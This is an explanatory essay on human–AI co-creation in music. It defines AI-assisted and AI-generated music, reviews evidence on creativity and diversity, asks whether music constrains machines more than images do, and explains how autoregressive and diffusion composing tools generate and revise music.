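# Human–AI co-creation in music composition and analysis: the evidence on assistance and replacement

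## Assistance and replacement in music: what the words mean and what is measured

Human–AI co-creation in music is the making or analysis of music by a person and a computer model, where both contribute material or decisions that shape the result. For example, a songwriter who has finished a verse might give it to a generative model, ask for the next eight bars, keep two of them, rewrite the rest and sing the result. A generative model learns statistical patterns from a large body of existing music and produces new material that fits those patterns and whatever the user supplies. A music scholar might give an analytical model the score of a string quartet movement, ask for the name and function of every chord, and then correct the list against her own hearing of the piece. An analytical model takes existing music and outputs a description of it, such as a chord label, a key or a probable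 composer.

Defenders of these models often describe them as assistants rather than replacements. IFPI, the global trade body for the recording industry, took roughly this line in July 2026, when it and seven other organisations announced a scheme for labelling recordings. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) describes artists as exploring AI to support their ideas and not to replace them. But it also cites Apple Music's figure that more than a third of the tracks uploaded there are "100% AI", which points the other way. The claim therefore needs testing, which is hard to do until "assistance" and "replacement" are clearly defined.

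### A few musical terms

Pitch is how high or low a note sounds, and it depends on how fast the air vibrates. When the rate of vibration doubles, we hear the same note an octave higher. Most Western music divides each octave into twelve equal steps. A scale is a selection of those steps, usually seven; the white keys of a piano from one C to the next give the scale of C major. Music is in a key when it mostly uses the notes of one scale and centers on one of them, the tonic. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* that listeners are very sensitive to notes from outside the key, which they hear as wrong notes.

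A chord is several notes that sound together, usually three or more. Its effect depends on the key. C, E and G make the home chord in C major, but in G major the same chord leads away from home. Scholars record this function with Roman numerals (I in C major, IV in G major), which are the labels the quartet scholar wants from her model. Metre is the regular grouping of beats into bars. Most pop songs have four beats to a bar, so the songwriter's eight bars contain thirty-two beats. In music theory, a voice is a single melodic line, whether sung or played. A string quartet usually has four voices, and many of its chords are just the notes those voices happen to sound together.

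Computers store music in two forms. Symbolic music is a list of notes with pitch, start and length, as in a printed score or a MIDI file (the common format for passing notes between keyboards and computers). Audio is the sound wave itself, stored as a series of samples, 44,100 a second on a CD. Eight bars of four beats last sixteen seconds at 120 beats a minute. A forty-note tune of that length takes 120 numbers in symbolic form and 705,600 numbers per loudspeaker channel as CD audio. The symbolic form leaves out the singer's tone, which audio contains, but it lets a songwriter move a single note. Doing the same in a finished recording is much harder because the wave is the sum of all the instruments.

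### From assisted to fully generated

Music is fully AI-generated when its sound comes entirely from a model and a person supplies at most a prompt or lyrics. For example, a user of Suno or Udio, two text-to-music generators, can type a few words about a song and receive a finished recording. Music is AI-assisted when a person composes, plays, edits or arranges it and a model contributes part of the material or the processing. The songwriter with her eight bars is making AI-assisted music.

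Assistance and replacement are regions on a scale, which researchers have divided in different ways. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied short stories and scientific hypotheses, not music, but their scheme can easily be applied to music. They split the work into having ideas, drafting and finalising, and note whether the person or the model does each. At one end, a person does all three. In between, a person may write a draft for the model to polish, or polish a draft that the model wrote. At the other end, the person copies the model's output unchanged.

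*How Much AI Is in This Track?* (Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues, 2026) measures the AI share of a recording rather than of the process that made it. Producers now mix AI drums, bass or vocals with human performances, each on its own layer, or stem. The AI share is the sound energy of the AI stems divided by the energy of all the stems, from 0 to 1. This measure is exact, but energy is a poor guide to importance. A soft AI melody over loud human drums gets a low number, and a human performance of a tune that a model wrote gets zero.

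Some definitions of co-creation are much stricter than the one above. Singh, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*, reviewed 62 papers and required a shared goal, ideas from both sides and mutual adaptation. One system that met their test, NOISA, monitors how engaged a performer is during an improvisation and adds quiet, fitting melodies when engagement drops. A songwriter who types one request and pastes in the answer would not qualify. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI music, is narrow in a different way, defining co-creation as a model remixing a human composition according to expert feedback. Experts reviewed only a small set of tracks, and software applied their comments to other compositions that sounded similar, so for many of these "co-created" pieces no person responded to the piece itself. Two studies of co-created music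 may therefore have very little in common, and it helps to check what the person did in each.

The recording industry's AI labels define the categories differently again. "AI-Generated" applies when a model produced all or the primary portion of a recording's creative elements. ARIA, the Australian recording industry's trade body, gives three examples: an AI lead vocal, an AI performance of a key instrumental part, and a track generated entirely from a prompt. "AI-Assisted" requires that humans perform the lead vocal and primary instruments. A song that a person writes and plays but an AI voice sings is therefore labelled "AI-Generated". IFPI leaves lyrics and composition outside the scheme for now, so a band can perform a song written entirely by a model without needing a label.

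The distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted music has practical consequences. ARIA bars fully AI-generated music from the Australian charts, and Deutsche Welle reports that it can remove an ineligible track, withdraw its accreditations and revoke a number-one award. The European Commission has been warier of the distinction, and removed the taxonomy separating AI-generated from AI-assisted material in the second draft of its code of practice on marking AI content.

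### Four questions inside "expand or narrow"

The question of whether AI expands or narrows human creative work contains four smaller ones. Is one person's piece better? Does that person's individual range grow, meaning the variety of ideas they explore or produce? Does collective diversity grow, meaning how much many people's works differ from one another? And who gets to make music and be paid for it? Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that much of the disagreement about AI and culture comes from confusing the novelty of a single work with the diversity of a population. I think this kind of confusion is even easier to see with individual range and collective diversity, which sound alike but can move in opposite directions.

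Individual range and collective diversity are just as easy to confuse, and they can move in opposite directions.

Suppose ten composers each know two ways to continue a verse, with no overlap between composers. If each writes one song using one of them, the ten songs will contain ten different continuations. Then a model suggests the same four new continuations to all ten composers. Each composer now has six options instead of two, and the total number of ideas in circulation rises from 20 to 24. But if each picks one of her six at random, the ten songs will contain on average only about 6.7 different continuations. Researchers would therefore find expansion if they counted the options and narrowing if they compared the finished songs.

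Something similar has happened outside music. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes an experiment by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch in which people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of ideas shared overlapping concepts, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people without it were all unique. Youngblood and colleagues found that any one participant's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a non-AI tool. Only the group's ideas narrowed, because everyone was drawing from the same source.

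Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for how this grows with use. Let x be the share of people who use the model, and let diversity D be the average difference between two works drawn at random. Then:

D(x) = (1 − x)² · D_alone + x² · D_with + 2x(1 − x) · D_between

The formula has terms for two works made alone, two made with the model, and one of each. In the invented example, if two songs count as 1 when their continuations differ and 0 when they match, the formula reduces to 1 − x²/9 for a large population. The loss of diversity when a tenth of composers use the model is a hundredth of the loss when all of them do, so a small trial could easily miss it. In the experiments, quality generally rose with use and diversity generally fell. Diversity fell fastest where people copied the model's output. Works to which both person and model contributed were more varied than copied ones, but less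 varied than those people made alone. This gives some support for preferring assistance to replacement, at least in text. More varied models and closer back-and-forth with the user also helped.

A musician might find the same loss hard to notice. *MADlibs* (2026), an analysis of the output of text-to-music models, raises the possibility of an "agency inversion", in which users steer their own songs with words while the model's tendencies do more to shape the music of the whole population. This is speculation, and the paper notes that it is hard to check because no definitive collection of all human-made music exists for comparison.

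Access and pay should be treated separately because the same tool can assist one person and replace another. Newman, Morris and Lee interviewed six music creators for *Human-AI Music Creation* (2023). One, a DJ, uses a 50-dollar AI program for mastering, the final adjustment of sound before release. An engineer would charge him hundreds of dollars per song. The program gives the DJ a way to release his music, but an engineer loses a fee. Access also depends on whose music the models were trained on. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025) argues that models that under-represent a tradition hurt its creators and small labels and leave listeners with less to discover.

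More makers also means more competition for attention. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). Evidence from books suggests that the effects of such an increase can be mixed. Youngblood and colleagues cite a study in which new Amazon releases roughly tripled and average quality fell, but the larger number of fairly good books raised the estimated value to readers by about 7%.

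### Kinds of evidence and their weak points

Experiments are the best way to measure a model's effects, because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without it. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, did this with 293 writers. Outside readers rated stories 8.1% higher for novelty when the writers could request up to five AI ideas than when they had no AI. But the stories in the AI groups were more similar to one another. The stories were only eight sentences long, however. Experiments usually set short, artificial tasks like this, while a songwriter may work on a song for months.

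In a listening test, people rate pieces of music or guess which ones a machine made. Guessing tests are popular but easy to misread. Lerch and colleagues observe that listeners may fail to tell a student's work from that of a model trained on student compositions. This result would show only that both sound amateur.

Observation, through interviews, workshops or a musician's own diary, gets much closer to real practice but usually covers only a handful of people. The six creators Newman and colleagues interviewed all worked in Western traditions, and most were students. Surveys reach far more people but record what they believe about their work, which can differ from what others find in it. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers with AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than the other writers rated theirs, although outside readers rated the stories written with AI ideas higher.

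Platform data, such as Deezer's counts, cover millions of tracks, but a platform receives only the finished file, with no record of how someone made it. Detection software is much more helpful for identifying fully human or fully AI-generated tracks than mixtures of the two. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues tested mixtures with a yes-or-no detector that was more than 99% accurate on pure tracks. When AI stems supplied 40 to 50% of the energy, the detector's median score was only 0.10 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The AI stems were human recordings they had passed through a neural audio codec, a compression model that leaves traces like those of a generator, so the score may differ for real AI parts. Still, a count of fully AI-generated tracks is probably a poor guide to how much assisted music is on a service.

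Finally, benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They make it easy to compare models, but they nearly always test the model alone. Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-AI Co-Creativity* that nobody yet knows whether a model that scores better alone also makes a better partner. A benchmark can show the quartet scholar how often a model's chord labels match an answer key, but not whether correcting them is quicker than starting from a blank score, or whether the model's first guess will sway how she hears the harmony.

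## Is music a more constrained domain for machines than images?

A program can mark the quartet scholar's chord labels right or wrong because theorists have written down the conventions of tonal music, that is, music in a key. Painters have no equally precise rulebook. This could suggest that music is a more constrained domain for machines than images, and that models will struggle with it more. But that claim combines two ideas, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the rules of key, metre and voice-leading (how each voice moves from one chord to the next) exclude most combinations of notes. The second is that listeners may tolerate fewer errors than viewers do. Notes sound together and in order, so a single wrong one stands out, while a stray brushstroke often goes unnoticed.

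### Counting melodies

There are 12⁸, or 429,981,696, possible eight-note melodies using the twelve pitches of one octave. If all eight notes must come from the same seven-note scale, 7⁸ = 5,764,801 remain, about 1.3%. Each melody note may also have to be consonant with a bass note beneath it, which roughly means that the two sound stable together. Theorists traditionally treat a third, fifth, sixth or octave above the bass as consonant, which leaves about four choices per note and 4⁸ = 65,536 melodies.

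The number of permitted melodies falls again when a rule links neighbouring notes. Traditional counterpoint, the craft of combining melodies, does not let two voices move straight from one fifth to another, or from one octave to another. If the bass changes under every note, only 28,642 of the 65,536 melodies obey this rule. Metre has a similar effect on rhythm. Using only one-beat and half-beat notes, a composer can write 510 different strings of one to eight notes, but only 34 of them last exactly four beats.

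These rules still leave a composer plenty of room. Roughly 10²⁷ melodies of 32 notes obey the scale rule. But that rule alone excludes all but about one melody in 31 million, so a machine picking notes at random would almost never find one that obeys it. The counts also don't measure quality, since one of the 65,536 consonant melodies over a held C in the bass is just C repeated eight times.

Nobody can do the same calculation for pictures, because there is no agreed list of acceptable brushstrokes to count. So the calculation supports the claim that tonal melody is highly constrained, but it can't show that tonal melody is more constrained than portraiture.

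### Why size is not constraint

Music and images differ in raw size. Four minutes of stereo sound at 44,100 samples a second is 240 × 44,100 × 2, or about 21.2 million numbers. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, is about 3.1 million, so the song is nearly seven times as large.

But size is how many numbers a file holds, while constraint is how small a share of the possible files people would accept. The forty-note tune in the previous section took thousands of times more numbers as CD audio than as a list of notes, yet the rules of key allow the same tunes in either form. Most of the extra numbers are very loosely constrained. Playing the tune in a more echoing room changes almost every sample, but nobody hears a wrong note. Similarly, brightening a portrait slightly changes almost every pixel, but people would still accept it.

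Length does cause a different problem, because small errors add up. *Efficient Long-Sequence Diffusion Modeling for Symbolic Music Generation* (2026) describes the failures of a diffusion model, which generates notes by starting from random noise and cleaning it up step by step. The model's longer pieces tended to lose their structure toward the end. It also wrote implausibly high and low notes and put too many notes in some chords, and the paper suggests explicit limits on pitch range and chord density.

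### How well people hear a wrong note

Experiments with altered melodies partly support the idea that a wrong note stands out. In *Random Feedback Makes Listeners Tone-Deaf*, Vuvan, Zendel and Peretz (2018) played four-bar melodies of about ten notes to people with less than five years of musical training. In half of the versions, the researchers had moved one note by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano, so that it fell outside the key. The listeners could detect these notes without knowing any music theory, because people absorb the habits of their own musical culture by hearing it. However, the researchers excluded eight recruits who scored no higher than 57% in the first round. Among the rest, those given random "correct" and "incorrect" signals became less accurate.

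Some wrong notes are easier to notice than others. Trainor and Trehub (1994), in *Key membership and implied harmony in Western tonal music*, distinguished three ways to change one note of a melody: the new note can fall outside the key, inside the key but outside the harmony the melody implies, or inside both. They note that earlier experiments had found that adults notice a change more readily when the new note is outside the key.

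The same pattern holds for chords. *Musical Expertise Modulates Early Processing of Syntactic Violations in Language* reports how well listeners detected substituted chords, using d′, a measure of sensitivity on which 0 is guessing. Non-musicians scored 2.22 when the substitute came from a distant key and 0.63 when it came from a closely related one, equivalent to about 87% and 62% correct for a listener with no bias towards either answer. Musicians scored 3.29 and 1.87, so training helped, but they also found the closely related chords harder to detect.

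Some evidence suggests that pitch errors affect listeners more than other kinds. *Pitch Syntax Violations Are Linked to Greater Skin Conductance Changes* describes a test in which researchers altered one note of a short melody, giving it either a pitch outside the key or the sound of a different instrument. The wrong pitch caused a larger change in skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, than the odd tone colour, which is perhaps the nearest thing in music to a stray brushstroke.

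The wrong notes used in laboratory studies are unusually blatant, though, whereas real ones tend to fit the music. *Units of Knowledge in Music Performance* (Palmer and van de Sande, 1993) found that pianists' wrong notes were related to the intended notes in harmony and scale more often than chance would produce. Many such errors pass unnoticed. In *Sounds Out of Pläce?* (Morsi, Tatsumi and colleagues, 2023), a piano teacher followed the scores while listening to an advanced pianist's two recordings of 25 études, and judged only 59% of the errors to be conspicuous. The researchers then played 31 people clips of 4 to 12 seconds from recordings by other pianists, who seemed to range from late beginners to early-advanced players. Listeners caught half of the passages that an annotator had marked as obvious mistakes, and only 37% of the passages they flagged were ones the annotator had marked,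 though the clips may have been too short to give enough context. *Real-time error correction and performance aid for MIDI instruments* (2020) describes an informal trial in which the researcher put artificial wrong notes into performances from a piano competition and could not recognise most of them afterwards.

Kat Agres's work offers an explanation of why some errors go unnoticed, in pictures as well as in music. *Musical Change Deafness* (Agres and Krumhansl, 2008) documented how often listeners miss changes in music. *Change detection and schematic processing in music* (Agres, 2019) drew on vision research showing that people remember the gist of a scene and overlook changes that leave it intact. Agres hypothesized that listeners likewise remember the tones that fit the expected pattern. On this account, listeners notice a wrong note only when it breaks the pattern, and viewers would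 notice a wrong brushstroke only when it does the same. None of these experiments compared hearing with vision directly, so they don't show whether listeners are less forgiving than viewers, or by how much.

### Rules that a program can check

Constraints also help machines. A rule that excludes most pieces gives a model a definite target, provided software can check it. *Symbolic Music Generation with Non-Differentiable Rule Guided Diffusion* (2024), for example, used rules about chord progression, note density and the mix of pitches to steer a model while it was generating. Liu and Tang (2026) went further in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* and made automatic checks the only feedback a model received during training.

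They asked language models to write single-line tunes in ABC notation, which writes a melody in ordinary text characters. Each request combined rules from eight families: key, metre, number of bars, pitch range, last note, permitted note lengths, largest leap and form. The form AABA, for instance, requires four units of four bars, with the first, second and fourth identical and the third different.

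The test set contained 2,180 requests, and existing models did badly on those with several rules. Llama-3.1-70B, a large general-purpose model, succeeded on 63.0% of the one-rule requests but only 4.4% of the four-rule ones. If the four rules were independent and each as easy to meet as a single rule, the expected success rate would be 0.63⁴, or about 16%. The lower result suggests that meeting one rule makes it harder to meet the others, although the mix of rules also differed between the two groups. On the mixed part of the test, 97% of the model's tunes were readable scores, but only 38% met the whole request. In one case, the model filled only half of every bar.

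Liu and Tang then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. For each request the model wrote eight tunes, and a program scored them. Tunes that the program could not read as valid scores earned zero. The others earned a reward R:

R = 0.7 × (average credit over the requested rules) + 0.3 × (1 if the tune meets every rule, otherwise 0)

Each rule earns a credit of 1 or 0, except form, where partly correct repetition earns partial credit. If a request has three rules, none of them about form, a tune scores about 0.23 for meeting one, 0.47 for meeting two and 1 for meeting all three. Training makes the model more likely to write tunes like those that beat the average of their group of eight. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from them. Early in training, this happened in 55.0% of groups when Liu and Tang used an all-or-nothing reward, and in 30.7% with partial credit.

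After 300 rounds of training, which took under four hours, the model's success rate over the whole test rose from 6.8% to 58.0%. The best untrained model, MiniMax-M3, reached 21.5%. On the mixed part of the test, the small model rose from 16.0% to 80.7%, according to the results table. The abstract gives 79.7%, which the table lists for the simpler all-or-nothing reward. That reward reached 54.5% over the whole test, so most of the gain came from having checkable rules, not from the refined scoring.

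Some of the highest scores overstate the model's ability, because every request in the one-rule and form sections of the test had also occurred in training. But the model also scored 59.5% on requests that paired rules that had never appeared together in training, while no untrained model scored above 19.5%. It did worse as the number of rules grew, meeting every rule in 41.9% of four-rule requests and 8.7% of seven-rule requests.

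Even a basic musical rule can be hard to check. A standard key-finding program matched the stated key for only 75% of 400 real tunes, so Liu and Tang accepted a tune if its header named the requested key and the program found either that key or its relative, the major or minor key that shares its scale. Their rules also cover much less than a harmony textbook does, because the tunes have one voice and therefore no chords or voice-leading to check.

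No listener rated the tunes, and Liu and Tang themselves warn against reading a compliance score as a quality score. *When Good Harmony Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this warning. In it, 57 people rated harmonisations of six melodies. One version followed an extra rule favouring stability, which cut chord changes by 70.3%. The software applied the rule as intended, but listeners found the result less natural and a worse fit to the melody. In *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) likewise warn that training on checklists in general may produce surface conformity without improving creativity.

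### Objections

Images have rules too, such as plausible anatomy and consistent perspective. One local error can also ruin an image, since viewers easily spot a sixth finger on a hand even if it covers a thousandth of the canvas. But a program can find errors more easily in a score than in an image file. A score lists its notes, so the program only has to count beats, whereas an image file has no list of fingers and the program must first recognise the hand. Notation makes this checking easy, not music itself, because a recording doesn't list its notes either. An animation file that stores a figure as a jointed skeleton would make anatomy similarly easy to check.

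A second problem is that much music breaks the rules in the worked counts. If up to two of the eight notes may fall outside the scale, as they often do in jazz, the number of acceptable melodies rises from 5,764,801 to 121,060,821, or from 1.3% of all melodies to 28%. Rossignol and colleagues point out that some music is not tonal at all, for example when the instruments have no definite pitch. Sound quality is not a fixed standard either, because, as Lerch and colleagues observe, distortion that would count as a fault in one recording may be what the artist wanted in another. Rules shrink the set of acceptable pieces within particular styles, by an amount that depends on the style.

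The success of audio generators counts against the idea that music is especially hard for machines because its errors are easy to hear. Suno and Udio produce whole songs as audio, which is far larger than a score and much harder to check, and they have found a sizeable market. Music's strict conventions may help them, because strong regularities are easier to learn than weak ones. A generator can learn the patterns typical of a key from thousands of recordings, much as the non-musicians studied by Vuvan and colleagues did from years of listening.

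Training data may also explain more than musical form does. *Vision-to-Music Generation* (2025), a survey of models that write music to match images or video, attributes the difficulty of building large symbolic models to limited data, while audio models can draw on large datasets. If constraint were the deciding factor, symbolic models should be further along, because their format is small and checkable. But Liu and Tang's model learned to follow rules without any musical examples, and when they first trained it on 12,890 examples from traditional Irish tunes, it ended up at 42.4% instead of 58.0%. Data probably matters more for style and expression than for following instructions.

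Access to recordings is also a legal question, and Lerch and colleagues note that the first lawsuits over training on copyrighted music have reached the courts. Rossignol and colleagues offer another explanation for music generation receiving less attention than image generation, which is that the field has no standard way to measure progress. Separating these causes would require comparing music and image models of equal size trained on equal amounts of data, and none of these papers does that.

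### Would full musical creativity need general intelligence?

Rohrmeier (2022) starts from the ways in which music is unconstrained and makes a much more ambitious claim. In *On Creativity, Music's AI Completeness, and Four Challenges for Artificial Musical Creativity*, he argues that musical creativity as a whole is "AI-complete", meaning that a machine could master all of it only with something close to general human intelligence. He excludes narrower tasks, such as imitating a given style, from this claim.

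He starts by comparing music with chess. Chess is a closed domain because the rules fix every legal move and winning settles whether a strategy was good. Some musical systems, such as counterpoint, resemble chess in that they define a huge space in which good solutions are hard to find. But no rule determines whether a piece convinces a listener, and a composer may break the rules on purpose. Mozart's *A Musical Joke* contains bad voice-leading and wrong key changes, which are funny because the audience knows Mozart could do better.

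Rohrmeier lists four things that a fully creative machine would need. The first is a model of the listener's mind, because surprise and delay work only if the composer can predict what the listener expects. The second is knowledge of the world. For example, Jimi Hendrix's version of "The Star-Spangled Banner" at Woodstock evokes sirens and guns, and listeners heard it as a protest against war. The third is a model of the body and the instrument, since part of the effect of Chopin's étude in thirds comes from the near impossibility of playing it precisely. The fourth is the ability to invent new kinds of problem as well as solve given ones. Programming a computer to put a fugue inside a sonata movement, as Liszt did, is already hard, but thinking of it was the greater achievement.

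Rohrmeier argues that a model can copy musical effects from its training data, where they are at least implicitly present, but that extending them requires feedback from something that works like a listener. His example is a failed cadence, a passage that prepares an ending and then withholds it. The hard task is to invent one that never occurred in the data and predict that it will work. He also doubts that larger collections of music alone would be enough, because many of the best ideas are unique and give a model little to generalise from.

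This reply has weakened since 2022, because models no longer learn from music alone. A language model trained on text about Woodstock has some knowledge of the world that MIDI files don't contain, though none of the studies above tested whether it can use that knowledge in music. The argument also has an internal problem. Rohrmeier allows that a successful machine might model the listener only implicitly, and he holds that what a system produces matters more than how. Any machine that succeeded would then count as having the required model, so the requirement gives little help in predicting which machines will fail.

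His argument also gives little support to the claim that music is the more constrained domain, because if full musical creativity requires general intelligence, full visual creativity surely does too. Paintings can refer to the world, quote other paintings and be funny, and one of Rohrmeier's own examples of art that depends on its context is Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal exhibited as a sculpture.

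The four requirements are much less of an obstacle to co-creation than to replacement, because a machine partner need not meet them alone. The songwriter already knows what her song is about, who will hear it and how high she can sing. Even for replacement, the argument applies mainly to music that depends on new ideas of this kind, and background music for a shop may need none of them.

### The version that survives

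The evidence supports only a narrower claim about notated music in a familiar tonal style, where most combinations of notes are unacceptable, software can check many of the rules that exclude them, and most listeners notice a note that clearly leaves the key. The broader claim, that music as a whole constrains machines more than images do, has too many exceptions, and there is no common measure for comparing the two. Tighter constraints also do not necessarily make a task harder, since Liu and Tang's small model improved because its rules were strict enough to check. A program of this kind could check whether the songwriter's next eight bars have the right number of beats and stay in key, but not whether a note outside the key would improve the verse.

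## How composing tools generate music and take direction

Composing tools generate music in two main ways. An autoregressive model writes a passage piece by piece, predicting each note or fragment of sound from what came before. A diffusion model starts with random noise for the whole passage and refines it into music over many steps. Both fit the music to what the user supplies, such as a verse, some chords or a written description. Researchers call this conditioning, and the kinds of input a tool accepts largely determine how much of the music the user still decides.

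### One token at a time

An autoregressive model treats music as a sequence of tokens, small units from a fixed list. In symbolic music, a token might be a pitch, a length or a complete note. For audio, a neural audio codec first converts the sound wave into a much shorter series of codes. If a codec stores 50 moments a second with four codes each, the songwriter's sixteen seconds take 3,200 codes instead of 705,600 samples per channel.

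During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a large body of existing music. The training program then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The probability of a whole piece is the product of these single predictions:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, and the upright bar means "given". To generate music, software runs the model on the music so far, draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A piano can therefore start playing the first notes before the model has produced the last. But the model doesn't revise earlier notes, so an odd note in bar 1 becomes part of what it continues from in bar 2.

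### Sampling temperature

The random draw can be more or less adventurous. Suppose that after the notes C, D, E in C major, a model gives F a probability of 50%, G 30%, C 15% and F sharp, which is outside the key, 5%. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, changes each probability p as follows:

new p = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

| Next note | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
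|---|---|---|---|
| F | 68.5% | 50% | 37.9% |
| G | 24.7% | 30% | 29.4% |
| C | 6.2% | 15% | 20.8% |
| F sharp | 0.7% | 5% | 12.0% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Near zero, the software almost always picks F, so the same opening keeps producing the same tune. If these odds applied to each of 32 notes, the melody would contain no F sharp about 80% of the time at T = 0.5, 19% at T = 1 and less than 2% at T = 2. Raising the temperature makes both welcome surprises and wrong notes more likely.

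*The Shape of Surprise* (Browne, 2025) reviews six AI music systems and argues that randomness is most useful within limits. To illustrate this, Browne compared 32-note melodies from a simple model trained on "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" with melodies of randomly chosen pitches. The trained model inevitably stayed in key more often, because it could only reuse notes from the tune, which are all in key. The comparison is therefore little evidence of whether the melodies were good.

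### Refining noise into sound

A diffusion model works on a whole passage at once. To train one, developers mix a known amount of random noise into a real recording and adjust the model until it can estimate the noise from the mixture. For each number x in the recording:

noisy value = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

Here ε is a random number, and a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). If a is 0.64, x is 0.5 and ε is −1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the model estimates ε as −0.9, the resulting estimate of x is (−0.2 + 0.54) ÷ 0.8 = 0.425, fairly close to the original 0.5.

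Because generation starts from pure noise, the model's first estimate is close to a blurred average of many possible recordings. The software removes only part of the estimated noise, runs the model on the slightly cleaner result and repeats this many times. Broad features tend to appear early and fine detail late. Different starting noise leads to a different piece.

Google's Lyria 3 uses latent diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed version of the audio rather than from the waveform itself, according to *Lyria 3* (2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the model's design. Google trained it on recordings with written captions, from which it learned to connect words with sounds. Riffusion, an older open-source system, generates music by applying diffusion to spectrograms, which are images of the energy in a sound at each frequency over time.

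### How much the composer decides

A model determines less of the music when the composer supplies more musical material, and it determines the most when working from a text prompt. Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, a guide for programmers, suggests specifying genre, instruments, tempo, key, mood and structure. Users can also supply their own lyrics, up to ten images and timed instructions, such as a soft beat for the first ten seconds and then a piano and a voice. The model still determines the melody, the chords, the singer's sound and the mix. Google also warns that results may vary between calls with the same prompt, so a user who likes everything except the bridge can't count on rewording the prompt to change only the bridge.

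In continuation, the composer supplies an opening and the model generates what follows. Dadman, Bremdal and Bergsland (2025), in *Workflow-Based Evaluation of Music Generation Systems*, call this seeded generation, as opposed to starting from scratch. An opening conveys style much more precisely than a description does. An autoregressive model can also use it easily, because the opening becomes the first part of the sequence.

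Inpainting, in which the model fills a gap, lets the composer control where the music ends up as well as where it starts. The songwriter might write bars 1, 2, 7 and 8 and leave the model to connect them with bars 3 to 6. Diffusion suits this task because software can hold the finished bars fixed while the model removes noise from the gap. With an autoregressive model, developers can put the bars after the gap at the front of the sequence, so the model's predictions take them into account. MIDI-GPT, a model for pieces with several instruments, can fill chosen bars or a whole instrument's part, and lets the user set features such as style and note density.

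To get a variation, the composer supplies a complete phrase and sets how far the new version may stray from it. A diffusion tool can do this by adding noise to the phrase and then removing it. A little noise gives a near copy, and a lot gives something barely related. The composer doesn't control which notes change, which is a problem if they want to keep a particular one.

*Amuse* (2024) describes a tool that suggests chords from an image, a piece of text or an audio clip. It opens as a small window over Hookpad, an online songwriting editor. For images and text, Amuse uses keywords to guide a model that generates a chord progression. A photograph contains no chords, so the model can choose among many progressions that might suit it. For audio, Amuse transcribes the chords already in the clip, which leaves much less to choose. Either way, the songwriter receives chord symbols that she can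 change one by one, and she still has to write the melody and words.

### Changing one bar

All of these methods produce a first version, but composers spend much of their time revising. A small example in ABC notation, the plain-text score format that Liu and Tang used, shows why this can be hard for a model:

```
X:1
M:4/4
L:1/4
K:C
C D E F | G E C2 |
```

The first line numbers the tune, and the next three give the metre, the basic note length (a quarter note, or one beat) and the key. Letters are notes, a 2 doubles a note's length and an upright line ends a bar. Suppose the songwriter wants to change bar 2 only, so that the tune ends on G. A correct answer would be:

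```
C D E F | E F G2 |
```

A language model normally answers by writing out the whole tune again, predicting every token, including those in bar 1. It might return this instead:

```
C E D F | E F G2 |
```

The new ending is what she wanted, but her opening has changed too. Even if the model copied every letter of bar 1, it could still spoil the bar by changing L:1/4 to L:1/8, which halves the length of every note.

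Such slips add up in longer pieces. Changing one bar of a 32-bar tune with four notes to a bar leaves 124 notes to copy. If the model copies each one correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it copies all 124 correctly only about 29% of the time. Software can avoid the problem here by pasting the new bar 2 into the old score. Pasting is harder for a request such as "add chords but leave the melody alone", which affects every bar.

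### Training a model to leave the rest alone

Fernandes, Briot and colleagues (2026), in *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition*, tried to teach a general-purpose language model to revise a score over a series of requests. Each request changes the existing score, with a rule for what must stay the same. They built 496,038 dialogues from Irish traditional tunes in ABC notation and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from 2024. In one test dialogue, the model wrote a tune in 6/8 time, added chords, rewrote bars 3 to 5 and moved the result to another key, working each time from its previous version.

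The test had 500 dialogues of three or four turns, with 1,750 replies from each version of the model. An automatic checker could rate only replies that contained a valid musical score, which were 29.37% of the original model's replies and 99.37% of the trained model's. Among those replies, the average rating for following the request was 0.72 for the original model and 0.98 for the trained one. If unusable replies count as zero, the averages are about 0.21 and 0.97.

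| Request | What had to stay the same | Results for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Add chords | The melody | Kept 4,639 of 4,644 melody bars; added the expected chords in 224 of 249 replies |
| Rewrite selected bars | Every other bar | Kept 8,886 of 9,043 other bars; changed 1,168 of 1,230 selected bars |
| Move to a new key | Rhythm and structure | Reached the requested key in 492 of 496 replies |

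The middle row shows the songwriter's request. The model kept an impressive 98.3% of the bars it should have left alone, but it still made 157 unwanted changes across 495 replies. The totals don't show whether these changes came one per reply, which would mean nearly a third of the edits damaged something else, or clustered in a few replies, which would be a much smaller problem.

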